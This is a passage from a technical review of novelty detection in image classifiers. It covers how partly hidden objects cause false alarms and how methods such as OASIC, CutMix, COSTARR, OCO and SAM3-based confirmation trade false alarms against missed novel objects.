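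This works for fur because fur is spread over the animal. If the muzzle takes up only four positions and the fence covers all four, the muzzle feature stays at zero, so the detector has to drop it. The builder can find out which features to drop by covering the same region in clear photographs of known objects and measuring which activations disappear. The correction is imperfect because each grid position also responds to pixels around it, so some of the fence's effect remains at the uncovered positions.

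### Finding and greying out the occluder

OASIC, the method that Gijzen and colleagues designed to name car models behind foliage, smoke and rubble, finds the hidden region by looking for anything that doesn't resemble the known objects. It takes four steps:

1. A program called AnomalyDINO compares small patches of the image with patches from clear reference photographs, and gives every pixel an anomaly value between 0 and 1.
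2. Otsu's method chooses a cut-off that divides the pixels into two groups with clearly different values.
3. OASIC paints every pixel above the cut-off a uniform mid-grey.
4. It averages the anomaly values over the whole image to estimate how severe the occlusion is, and picks a classifier fine-tuned for that severity.

Otsu's method chooses the cut-off that maximises ω₀ω₁(μ₀ − μ₁)², where ω₀ and ω₁ are the shares of pixels on either side of the cut-off and μ₀ and μ₁ are the average anomaly values of those pixels. Each classifier in the pool learned from images with a random share of their area greyed out, up to a maximum that differed between classifiers (0%, 10%, 20% and so on). Each tended to do best on images with occlusion close to its own maximum, so OASIC selects among them.

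Gijzen and colleagues scored each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against occlusion level. OASIC scored 23.7 points higher than a classifier trained on clear images and 18.5 points higher than one trained on images with vegetation pasted over them. Training with pasted vegetation alone therefore gained only 5.2 points. Greying and selection both contributed, and together they accounted for most of the improvement.

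The next table shows how well AnomalyDINO located the occluder, measured by AUROC in per cent. Here, AUROC is the probability that a covered pixel gets a higher anomaly value than an uncovered one.

| Share of image covered | Vegetation | Smoke | Rubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.6 | 94.5 | 94.4 |
| 40% | 93.0 | 91.8 | 90.3 |
| 60% | 86.8 | 87.8 | 82.3 |
| 80% | 66.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 |

With rubble over 80% of the image, AnomalyDINO was not much better than chance. A detector that used this map would often discard visible parts of the object and keep the rubble. Otsu's method returns a cut-off even when the object is in full view, so it can grey out visible parts.

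### When the segmenter marks a novel object as the occluder

AnomalyDINO marks whatever looks unlike the reference photographs, including novel objects. Gijzen and colleagues did not face this problem because they tested only known car models, but in the dog example, the segmenter could mark the unknown animal's strange muzzle as an occluder.

| Image | Ratio if the segmenter marks only real occluders | Ratio if it marks everything unfamiliar |
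|---|---|---|
| Dog in full view | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| Dog with its muzzle behind a slat | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Unknown animal with a strange muzzle, in full view | 5/8 | 5/5 |

The mistake removes the only evidence of novelty, so the unknown animal gets the same perfect ratio as a dog. If the whole animal looks unfamiliar, the segmenter may grey out all of it. A visible-part score then has no input and should return "not enough visible", even though the animal was in full view.

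A test that counts only false alarms would miss this. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, the detector caught 8 of 10 novel objects and raised 90 false alarms on half-hidden known objects and about 35 on clear ones. Suppose greying reduces the 90 to 30 but also hides the telltale part of 3 of the 8 novel objects the detector had caught. False alarms fall by almost half, but missed novelties rise from 2 to 5, and the share of alarms that are real barely changes, from 6% to 7%.

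One safeguard is to require evidence that a region is an occluder. A segmenter that takes a text description such as "vegetation" can provide this evidence without comparing the region with the known objects. Gijzen and colleagues tested one, OVSeg, and with 80% of the image covered it located vegetation better than AnomalyDINO (73.9% against 66.8%). But it stayed close to chance on smoke and rubble at every level of coverage, and it can detect only occluders that someone has named. A depth camera might also help, since an occluder must be nearer to the camera than the object it covers.

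Another safeguard is to score the image with and without greying. If only the original raises an alarm, the system can return "not enough visible" and take another look. Greying can then delay a correct alarm but can't turn it into an acceptance. The builder should also run the segmenter on novel objects in full view and use the objects' outlines to measure how much of each object it marks.

### Training on partial views

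A builder can also train the network to recognise objects from fewer parts. Cutout, the simplest method of this kind, blacks out a square of each training image and leaves the label unchanged. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, compared it with Mixup, which blends two whole images and their labels, and with their own method, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another:

x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B

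ỹ = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B

M is 1 where the first image's pixels remain and 0 where a rectangle from the second image replaces them, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The labels are mixed in proportion to area, with the first image's share set by λ, a random number between 0 and 1. For example, if λ is 0.6 and the images are 224 × 224 pixels, a square of about 142 × 142 pixels from a cat picture replaces part of a dog picture, and the label becomes 60% dog and 40% cat.

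Cutout and CutMix are both meant to make the network use an object's less distinctive parts. When Yun and colleagues blacked out part of a picture of a Saint Bernard, heat maps showed the network relying on areas such as the dog's belly. On clear ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.7% with ordinary training, 22.9% with Cutout, 22.6% with Mixup and 21.4% with CutMix.

The effect on novelty detection depends on how the network learns to recognize dogs without the muzzle. The table shows two possibilities for the invented detector. A lenient network gives the full dog score to anything with three of the four features. A more discriminative network learns an additional feature, a coat texture found only on dogs, which adds 3 points.

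| Image | Original network | Lenient network | Network with a coat feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in full view | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Dog with its muzzle hidden | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Unknown animal with a strange muzzle | 5 | 8 | 5 |

With a threshold of 6, both new networks accept the half-hidden dog, but the lenient one also accepts the unknown animal. Testing with clear photographs of dogs would not reveal this difference, nor would an occlusion test without novel objects.

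### Evidence on both sides of the trade-off

Published results conflict on whether this kind of training harms novelty detection. Yun and colleagues report that CutMix improved detection of out-of-distribution images, while Mixup and Cutout made it worse. *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation for Classification* (2021) tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, a set of novel images that tend to fool classifiers. Ordinary training gave the best detection, and every network trained with augmentation was highly overconfident on the novel images.

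In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, *RegMixup* (2022) found that randomly alternating between Mixup and CutMix gave very good accuracy but less competitive novelty detection. Its own method, which adds a Mixup term to the ordinary training loss, did better than CutMix in most cases.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested 56 ResNet-50 networks, trained on ImageNet in different ways, with 21 detection scores on eight sets of novel images. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and its AUROC averaged over scores and sets, both in per cent. AugMix combines several altered copies of the same image, so the label doesn't change.

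| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 88.9 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| RegMixup | 76.7 | 88.1 |
| Mixup | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |

CutMix gave the highest accuracy of the five and the lowest AUROC. Krumpl and colleagues found that Mixup and CutMix narrowed the range of maximum logits and increased the overlap between known and novel images. A lenient network would produce this result, but mixed labels could also explain it. An output of 60% dog and 40% cat requires a dog logit only 0.4 above the cat logit (log(0.6/0.4)), while 99% dog and 1% cat requires a gap of 4.6. Training on mixed labels can therefore lead to smaller logits, even for an object in full view.

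The order in the table is consistent with this second explanation, since AugMix doesn't mix labels and RegMixup trains on unmixed labels as well as mixed ones. Cutout is evidence against it, because it leaves labels unchanged and still made detection worse in the tests by Yun and colleagues. Both causes may contribute. Training the same network once with hidden parts and unmixed labels, and once with mixed labels and nothing hidden, would help to separate their effects.

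The choice of score may also explain some of the disagreement. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, the combination of training method and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. An improvement with one score on one data set is therefore weak evidence about another detector. For heavily augmented networks, they recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, because such scores depend less on the size of individual activations.

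These comparisons also measure only the harm that training on partial views might do. They don't show how much this training reduces false alarms on half-hidden known objects, which is the benefit the builder wants. The builder has to measure both on the same network.

### Training on auxiliary classes

Adding training classes is a way to get more distinctive features without hiding anything. Dietterich and Guyer predicted in 2022 that this would improve novelty detection, and tested it on CIFAR-100 with 10 known classes, 10 novel ones and the other 80 as auxiliary classes. They trained one network on the known classes and another on both the known and auxiliary classes. For both networks, the familiarity score was the largest logit among the known classes, so the auxiliary classes affected only the features.

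Training with auxiliary classes raised the average AUROC over five random splits from 0.757 to 0.886, with standard deviations of about 0.035. If the scores for familiar and novel images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 25% of novel images with ordinary training and 52% with auxiliary classes.

Training with auxiliary classes also made many features more specialised. Dietterich and Guyer counted a feature as active when it exceeded the 60th percentile of activations on known images. With ordinary training, most of the 384 features were active on 30–50% of the known images, and none on fewer than 20%. With auxiliary classes, many were active less often, including five that were active on at most 2% of the images, but 20 were active on at least 70%.

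A larger gap between known and novel scores allows a lower threshold, which reduces false alarms on partly hidden objects. Suppose a fence lowers known scores by half a standard deviation, about as much as blurring did in the PASCAL VOC test. With either network, a threshold that flags 5% of clear known images would then flag about 13% of half-hidden ones. But the network with auxiliary classes can use a lower threshold and still catch 25% of novel images. At that threshold, it would flag about 1% of clear known images and 3% of half-hidden ones. These results are calculated under the bell-curve assumption because the experiment did not include hidden objects.

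The gain may also be smaller in practice. The 80 auxiliary classes added eight times as many images as the known classes had, and the experiment did not test whether more images of the known classes would have helped as much. CIFAR-100 also contains groups of related classes, such as several kinds of tree, so many novel classes probably had close relatives among the auxiliary ones. The gain would probably be smaller for novel objects that resemble nothing in the training data.

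Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones after auxiliary training, so the detector still relied on missing familiarity.

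## Looking for features that no known class has

A photo of a dog with its muzzle hidden behind a fence and a photo of an unknown animal with a scaly muzzle both show no dog muzzle, but only the second shows scales. A detector that responded to the scales and ignored the missing muzzle could flag the unknown animal and accept the dog. It would need positive evidence of novelty, meaning a pattern that no known class produces.

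### A novel object beside a known one

Positive evidence would also help with missed novelty, the opposite error. Suppose a photograph shows a dog in full view next to the scaly animal. In the invented detector, each feature is 1 if the encoder finds the pattern anywhere in the picture, so the dog is enough to activate the features for ears, muzzle, legs and fur. The dog logit is 8, the same as without the scaly animal, and the detector accepts the picture. Dietterich and Guyer warn that familiarity scores will overlook novel objects in this situation.

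*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a dog and a shark in the sea, where the dog is a known class and the shark is novel. An ordinary classifier attended mainly to the dog and made its prediction with 52.90% confidence.

A novel object can also escape detection on its own if it looks enough like a known class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which classifiers tend to mistake such objects for known classes with high confidence.

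Dietterich and Guyer proposed searching for regions of an image that look interesting but activate few known features. In the photograph of the two animals, the scaly animal's region could raise an alarm even though the dog logit is high. The method for judging which regions look interesting would have to work for objects outside the known classes, or the detector would skip the scaly animal.

Under this proposal, the detector might accept the dog but still flag a fence slat, because the slat has clear edges and may activate few known features. To prevent this, a builder would have to train the system to recognise common occluders as well as the known classes.

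### Parts of the image that the network cannot explain

An early attempt to combine the two kinds of evidence came from Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*. Their anomaly score is high for unusual images and has two parts:

A(x) = F(x) + w · G(x)

F measures missing familiarity by adding the distances from the image's feature vector to the two nearest feature vectors of normal training images. G measures how much of the image the network leaves unexplained, and w sets the balance between F and G.

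They compute G with a B-cos network. For any one image, the layers of such a network are together equivalent to a single set of weights on the input, and training pushes these weights to line up with the parts of the image that raise the output. G is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the weights and the image. If an image has four equally bright patches and the weights match three of them but are zero on the fourth, the cosine is 0.87 and G is 0.13.

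Sivaprasad and Fritz tested the method on eight data sets, treating one class at a time as normal. They report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies than the best earlier method on difficult benchmarks. Their average AUROC across the eight data sets is 94.6%, only slightly above the next-best method's 93.9%, although they describe the improvement as more than 2.5%. On MVTec, a set of photographs of industrial products with defects, their method reached 89.3%, well below the 99.1% of a method specialised for such defects.

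G does not depend on what the unexplained patch contains. If the fourth patch shows a fence slat in front of a dog, G is 0.13, the same as if it showed scales. Adding G to a familiarity score could therefore penalise a half-hidden dog twice, once for the missing muzzle and once for the slat.

### How COSTARR scores an image

COSTARR, the score that Rabinowitz and colleagues designed to recover what the last layer suppresses, needs no retraining. It works on the feature vector z and the class weights of an existing classifier, in five steps:

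1. It finds the class m with the largest logit.
2. It multiplies each feature by its weight for class m. The result is a weighted vector h, whose entries add up to the logit (apart from any added constant).
3. It joins z and h into one long vector c, and computes the cosine between c and the average long vector of class m. The average covers only training images that the classifier named correctly.
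4. It rescales the logit to a number λ between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest logits found on correctly classified training images.
5. It multiplies λ by the similarity.

The cosine can be negative, so COSTARR shifts it to run from 0 to 1:

similarity = ½ · (1 + cos(c, μₘ))

COSTARR score = λ · similarity

Here μₘ is the average long vector of class m. The weighted half of c shows whether the image has the features that count for the class. The unweighted half also includes features that have zero weight for the class. In the invented detector, scales have zero weight for dog, so they don't appear in the weighted half but remain in the unweighted half, where they move the vector away from the average vector for dog.

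For the ImageNet class with average logits of 8.959 for known images and 8.143 for novel ones, the average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369. The novel images had 91% of the known images' average logit but only 57% of their average COSTARR score, so COSTARR separated the averages more than the logits did. These novel images were the ones the network had most confidently placed in the class, which makes them examples of Lang's familiarity trap. However, this is one class on one network, and averages do not show how much the two groups overlap.

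The wider results also favour COSTARR. The table gives AUROC with ordinary ImageNet photographs as known and NINCO as novel.

| Network | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax probability | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.729 | 0.768 | 0.722 | 0.816 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.765 | 0.799 | 0.817 | 0.863 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.820 | 0.831 | 0.864 | 0.875 |
| ViT-H | 0.786 | 0.828 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
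| Hiera-H | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.872 | 0.907 |

COSTARR beat the maximum logit by 0.055 to 0.121. Its lead over PostMax was 0.011 on ConvNeXtV2-H and 0.094 on ResNet-50.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also chose a threshold using one set of known and novel images, then measured accuracy on others. They counted a known image as correct only if the detector accepted it and the classifier named it correctly. COSTARR had the highest accuracy on all five networks and all four novel data sets, although on ConvNeXtV2-H with NINCO it led PostMax by only 0.001 (0.756 against 0.755). Choosing the threshold this way requires some novel images, which someone building a detector may not have.

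### COSTARR when part of a known object is missing

COSTARR multiplies the similarity by the rescaled logit, so anything that lowers the logit lowers the score. The next table applies the five steps to the invented detector. The features are ears, muzzle, legs, fur and scales, and their weights for the dog class are 2, 3, 1, 2 and 0. The dog in full view serves as the average dog. Logits run from 0 to 10, and λ is the logit divided by 10.

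| Image | Features | λ | Similarity | COSTARR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in full view | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.800 |
| Dog with every activation halved | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.400 |
| Dog with its muzzle behind a slat | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.435 |
| Unknown animal with a scaly muzzle | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.427 |
| The same animal with stronger scales | 1, 0, 1, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.390 |

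Both factors are lower for the half-hidden dog. Its logit falls from 8 to 5, and its similarity falls because the muzzle is missing from both halves of the long vector. With the scales applied, the unknown animal scores slightly lower than the dog, 0.427 against 0.435. That gap is too small for a useful threshold, though stronger scales widen it.

The slat can also remove the gap. It may activate a feature learned from pictures of cages, which has zero weight for dog. If that feature is as active as the scales are in the fourth row, the dog's score is also 0.427. COSTARR can detect an unexpected feature in an image, but not whether the feature belongs to the object or to something in front of it.

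The dog with halved activations has perfect similarity, and its score is low only because its logit is small. Rabinowitz and colleagues keep the scale of the logits because they regard it as informative, and they mention that a smaller version of an object often has a smaller logit. Keeping the scale is therefore a drawback for someone trying to avoid false alarms on small objects.

Their experiments suggest that the logit contributes little. When they ignored it and picked the class with the highest similarity, the area under the open-set classification rate curve on NINCO fell from 0.812 to 0.809 for Hiera-H, from 0.782 to 0.775 for ConvNeXtV2-H and from 0.699 to 0.690 for ResNet-50. A builder whose camera sees many small or faint objects could reasonably try the version without the logit first. It would accept the dog with halved activations, but it would still give the dog behind the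 slat almost the same score as the unknown animal.

A wrong class label also lowers the similarity. If the slat makes the classifier label the dog a wolf, COSTARR compares the dog with the average wolf. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that rejecting such images may help, since a wrong label would cause errors later. Rejecting the dog is reasonable under the expected-failure rule but is a false alarm under the new-class rule.

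The benchmark results above do not measure the effect of occlusion, because the known images are ordinary ImageNet photographs and the comparisons do not group them by how much of the object is visible. COSTARR is a stronger general detector than the maximum logit on these networks, but its false-alarm rate on half-hidden objects is unknown.

### Distance from the directions in which known images vary

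Residual scores look for novelty in directions that known images hardly use. Principal component analysis finds the directions in feature space along which the training features vary most. Let the columns of V be the main directions, each of length 1, and let z be the feature vector after subtracting the training average. The residual is the length of whatever these directions cannot reproduce:

r(z) = ‖z − VVᵀz‖

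The detector raises the alarm when the residual is high. In an invented example, the features for ears and muzzle always have equal values in known images, and a third feature, scales, is always zero. Known images then vary along one main direction. For simplicity, the training average is zero.

| Image | Ears, muzzle, scales | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Dog in full view | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Dog with both activations halved | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 |
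| Dog with its muzzle behind a slat | 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 |
| Unknown animal with a scaly muzzle | 1, 0, 1 | 1.22 |
| Object with none of these features | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A uniform loss of activation does not affect the residual, though it would cause a false alarm with the maximum logit. Hiding only the muzzle breaks the usual relation between ears and muzzle, which moves the dog away from the main direction even though nothing new is in view. A third of the unknown animal's squared residual (0.5 of 1.5) comes from the same broken relation, and the rest comes from the scales. The object in the last row activates no features, so its residual is zero and the detector misses it.

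NECO, a related method, has not proved more tolerant of degraded known images than the maximum logit. Dai and colleagues describe it as measuring the distance between the original features and their reconstruction from the main directions. They tested both methods on an ImageNet vision transformer with five novel data sets, first with ordinary known photographs and then with the full-spectrum additions of corrupted images, renditions and newly collected photographs. NECO's average AUROC fell 14.5 points, from 83.20% to 68.71%, and the maximum logit's fell 14.3 points, from 82.46% to 68.21%. These additions mix many kinds of change, so the results do not isolate the effect of missing parts.

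### Unusual combinations of objects

Dai and colleagues look for novelty in how the contents of an image combine. Their method, OCO, uses slot attention to divide an image's features among six slots, ideally with one object or part in each. A classifier assigns a known class to each slot, and OCO records which combinations of classes occur in the training images, including how many slots each class takes up.

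A new image then falls into one of three cases, each with its own familiarity score:

- If all six slots have the same class, the score is the confidence of the combined prediction times the highest confidence of any slot.
- If the slots have several classes in a combination seen in training, the score is high when at least one of two classes is likely to be present.
- If the combination never occurred in training, the score is just the highest confidence of any slot.

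For two classes with highest slot confidences p and q, the second score is pq + p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If the highest slot confidences are 0.6 for dog and 0.5 for cat, the score is 0.8 for a familiar combination and 0.6 for an unfamiliar one. With more than two classes, OCO pairs the most confident class with each of the others and averages the results.

For the dog and the shark, combining the slots reduced the confidence from 52.90% to 20.80%. Across the five novel data sets, OCO had an average AUROC of 86.04% with the vision transformer and 87.75% with DINOv2, ahead of the next-best methods by 2.1 and 0.7 points. Including shifted images among the known ones reduced OCO's AUROC less than the maximum logit's, with drops of 10.4 and 13.6 points respectively when using DINOv2.

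These results are encouraging for degraded images. One possible reason for them is that a single slot may still recognise an object when the combined prediction is wrong. In another test, Dai and colleagues counted a known image as correctly classified if any of the six slots had the right class, which raised accuracy on corrupted images of 200 ImageNet classes from 76.20% to 82.30%. Some gain would be expected anyway, because six guesses are right more often than one.

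Hiding part of an object could still make a familiar combination unfamiliar. A dog with four slots and a cat with two form a different combination from a dog with three and a cat with three. If a fence covers part of the dog, the dog may lose a slot to the fence or the cat, and the new combination may never have appeared in training. This follows from how OCO records combinations, but how often it happens is unknown.

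The slots also do not always match real objects. In one photograph of a kelpie, a breed of dog, the slots that covered the background produced the classes "slug" and "stick insect". Such errors do no harm if the training images produced them too, but an unfamiliar fence could cause new ones. When Dai and colleagues trained without the loss term that helps the slots separate objects, the co-occurrence scores made detection worse, raising the share of novel images accepted at the 95% threshold from 35.99% to 41.77%. With the term, the scores lowered that share from 30.70% to 28.23%.

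Known classes can also appear in unusual combinations. A method that learns to associate dogs with grass may give a low score to a dog swimming in the sea. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that OCO's performance is only average on small objects, because a fixed number of slots may not capture their edges well. They report no separate figures for small objects.

### Asking a segmentation model to confirm the class

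*SAM3-O2D2* checks an object detector's labels with SAM3, a large model that finds objects in an image from a text prompt. Suppose the detector draws a box around an elephant, which is a novel class, and labels it a cow. The method then prompts SAM3 with "cow". If SAM3 finds a cow in roughly the same place with enough confidence, the method accepts the object. Otherwise, it raises an alarm.

Two boxes are in "roughly the same place" if their overlap is at least 20% of the area they cover together. This threshold allows for an object detector that boxes only the visible part of an object. If its box covers half of a dog and SAM3's box covers the whole dog, the overlap is 50%. In one test, random errors moved each edge of the detector's boxes by up to a quarter of the box's width or height, and the AUROC stayed at about 97.5%.

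The main comparison is with RONIN, which repaints each object as a member of its predicted class and measures how much the object changes. With PASCAL VOC as known and MS-COCO as novel, confirmation by SAM3 had an AUROC of 97.52%, compared with 92.31% for RONIN. On BDD100K, confirmation by SAM3 had 98.46% and RONIN had 92.90%. The next table divides the PASCAL VOC comparison by object size. "Missed" is the share of novel objects accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known ones.

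| Object size | Confirmation by SAM3, AUROC | Confirmation by SAM3, missed | RONIN, AUROC | RONIN, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 98.29 | 3.72% | 94.71 | 21.14% |
| Medium | 94.74 | 14.49% | 74.65 | 52.17% |
| Small | 90.76 | 21.74% | 51.09 | 86.96% |

The ranking of small objects is far better than RONIN's. But *SAM3-O2D2* calculated the results separately for each size, so 5% of known objects raise an alarm in every row by construction. The table does not show how many small known objects would raise an alarm at a threshold shared by all sizes. The paper gives no separate results for occluded objects.

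It does give a rare breakdown of false alarms. At the threshold that flags 5% of known PASCAL VOC objects, SAM3 failed to confirm a correctly detected object in 0.27% of cases. The other 4.73% came from the object detector, which had given the wrong class or boxed something that was not an object. SAM3 missed one "chair", for example, because the object looked more like an armchair.

Wrong labels are also a likely source of false alarms on half-hidden objects. If the object detector labels a dog behind a fence as a horse, SAM3 looks for a horse, finds none, and the system flags the dog as novel. A builder could prompt SAM3 with the other known classes before accepting that alarm. Extra prompts add little time because the largest part of the computation runs once per image. After that step, one prompt took about 36 milliseconds and three took 53. The extra prompts would also give a novel object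 more chances to match a known class, so the builder would have to measure missed novelty again.

SAM3's failure to find a cow is still only a sign of missing familiarity. The method does well because SAM3 has learned far more categories than the object detector and recognises ordinary objects more reliably, which should reduce false alarms even without positive evidence of novelty. Finding an elephant would be positive evidence, but someone would have to think of searching for one.

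In the usual tests, known and novel objects never share a picture, and detection was best with no overlap requirement, when a cow anywhere in the picture could confirm the box. When *SAM3-O2D2* used MS-COCO photographs that could contain both, dropping the requirement raised the share of novel objects missed from 16.19% to 20.63%. The usual benchmark therefore favours a setting that can miss a novel object because a known one is elsewhere in the picture.

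A more basic limit is that the method scores only the boxes it gets from the object detector. On the novel test sets, the object detector drew no box in 37% to 76% of the pictures, depending on the data sets, and the AUROC excludes those pictures. A system meant to report every unfamiliar object would need another way to find them, such as the interesting regions that Dietterich and Guyer proposed.

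### When unfamiliar-looking details are harder to detect

Methods that search for novelty rely on the assumption that a detail unlike anything in the known classes will stand out. Anthony and colleagues found the reverse for small, hard-to-detect details. They call this the Invisible Gorilla effect, after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

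Their main example is the skin lesion classifier, in a study that counts ink marks as out-of-distribution. The lesions are reddish, and some of the ink is red. They report that the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, although black ink looks less like a lesion.

They tested 40 detection methods with 3,795 settings and saw the same pattern in most of them. On the real skin images, the average AUROC was lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones, by 7.1 points with methods that use the network's hidden features and by 1.5 points with methods that use its outputs or last features. Photographs with red marks might differ from those with black marks in other ways, so they also recoloured the colour charts in some pictures, and the effect remained.

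An experiment with chest X-rays gives the strongest evidence that the effect depends on what the network has learned to look for. The network detected enlarged hearts, which appear bright. Anthony and colleagues added small squares covering 1% of the image, and the Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the heart in every training image and trained new networks, the score detected dark squares better.

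Their explanation is that the Mahalanobis score divides each deviation by the normal spread in that direction, so even a large change of colour adds little to the distance if it moves the features mainly along high-variance directions.

To test this, Anthony and colleagues measured how well each principal direction separated images with similar colours from images with dissimilar ones. Directions with more variance tended to separate them better (rank correlation 0.47). This supports the explanation, but a correlation of that size doesn't rule out other causes.

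The same explanation suggests that residual scores should be especially vulnerable, because they discard the high-variance directions completely. On the industrial images, the residual score's AUROC was 86.1% for ink that resembled the pill and 69.0% for ink that did not. For metal nuts, the AUROCs were 78.3% and 70.9%. These sets contain only 18 pills and 16 nuts with ink, so the size of each gap is uncertain.

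The proposed remedy removes what they call the nuisance subspace. It consists of the five principal directions that best separate the two groups of colours. If the columns of U are these directions, the corrected feature vector is:

z⊥ = (I − UUᵀ)z

The detector then computes its usual score from z⊥. Anthony and colleagues found the five directions using colour charts and tested the correction on ink, so it did not depend on having seen the same kind of mark. The correction noticeably narrowed the gap for several methods based on hidden features. A builder still needs examples of unfamiliar marks in different colours to find the directions.

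Randomly varying the colours during training was less reliable. Strong variation reduced the gap between similar and dissimilar ink from 15.5 points to 10.3 for a score based on nearest neighbours, but widened it from about 6 points to 9.8 for CoP, another feature-based score. Strong variation also reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points.

The study did not test partly hidden objects, but its results suggest that an occluder's colour could affect false alarms. If the effect carries over, a brown branch in front of a brown dog may raise more alarms than a blue pole that hides the same pixels. An occlusion test should include occluders that match the object's colour and occluders that contrast with it. The nuisance correction should be tested the same way, because a change that makes black ink easier to detect may also make a black fence post look more novel.
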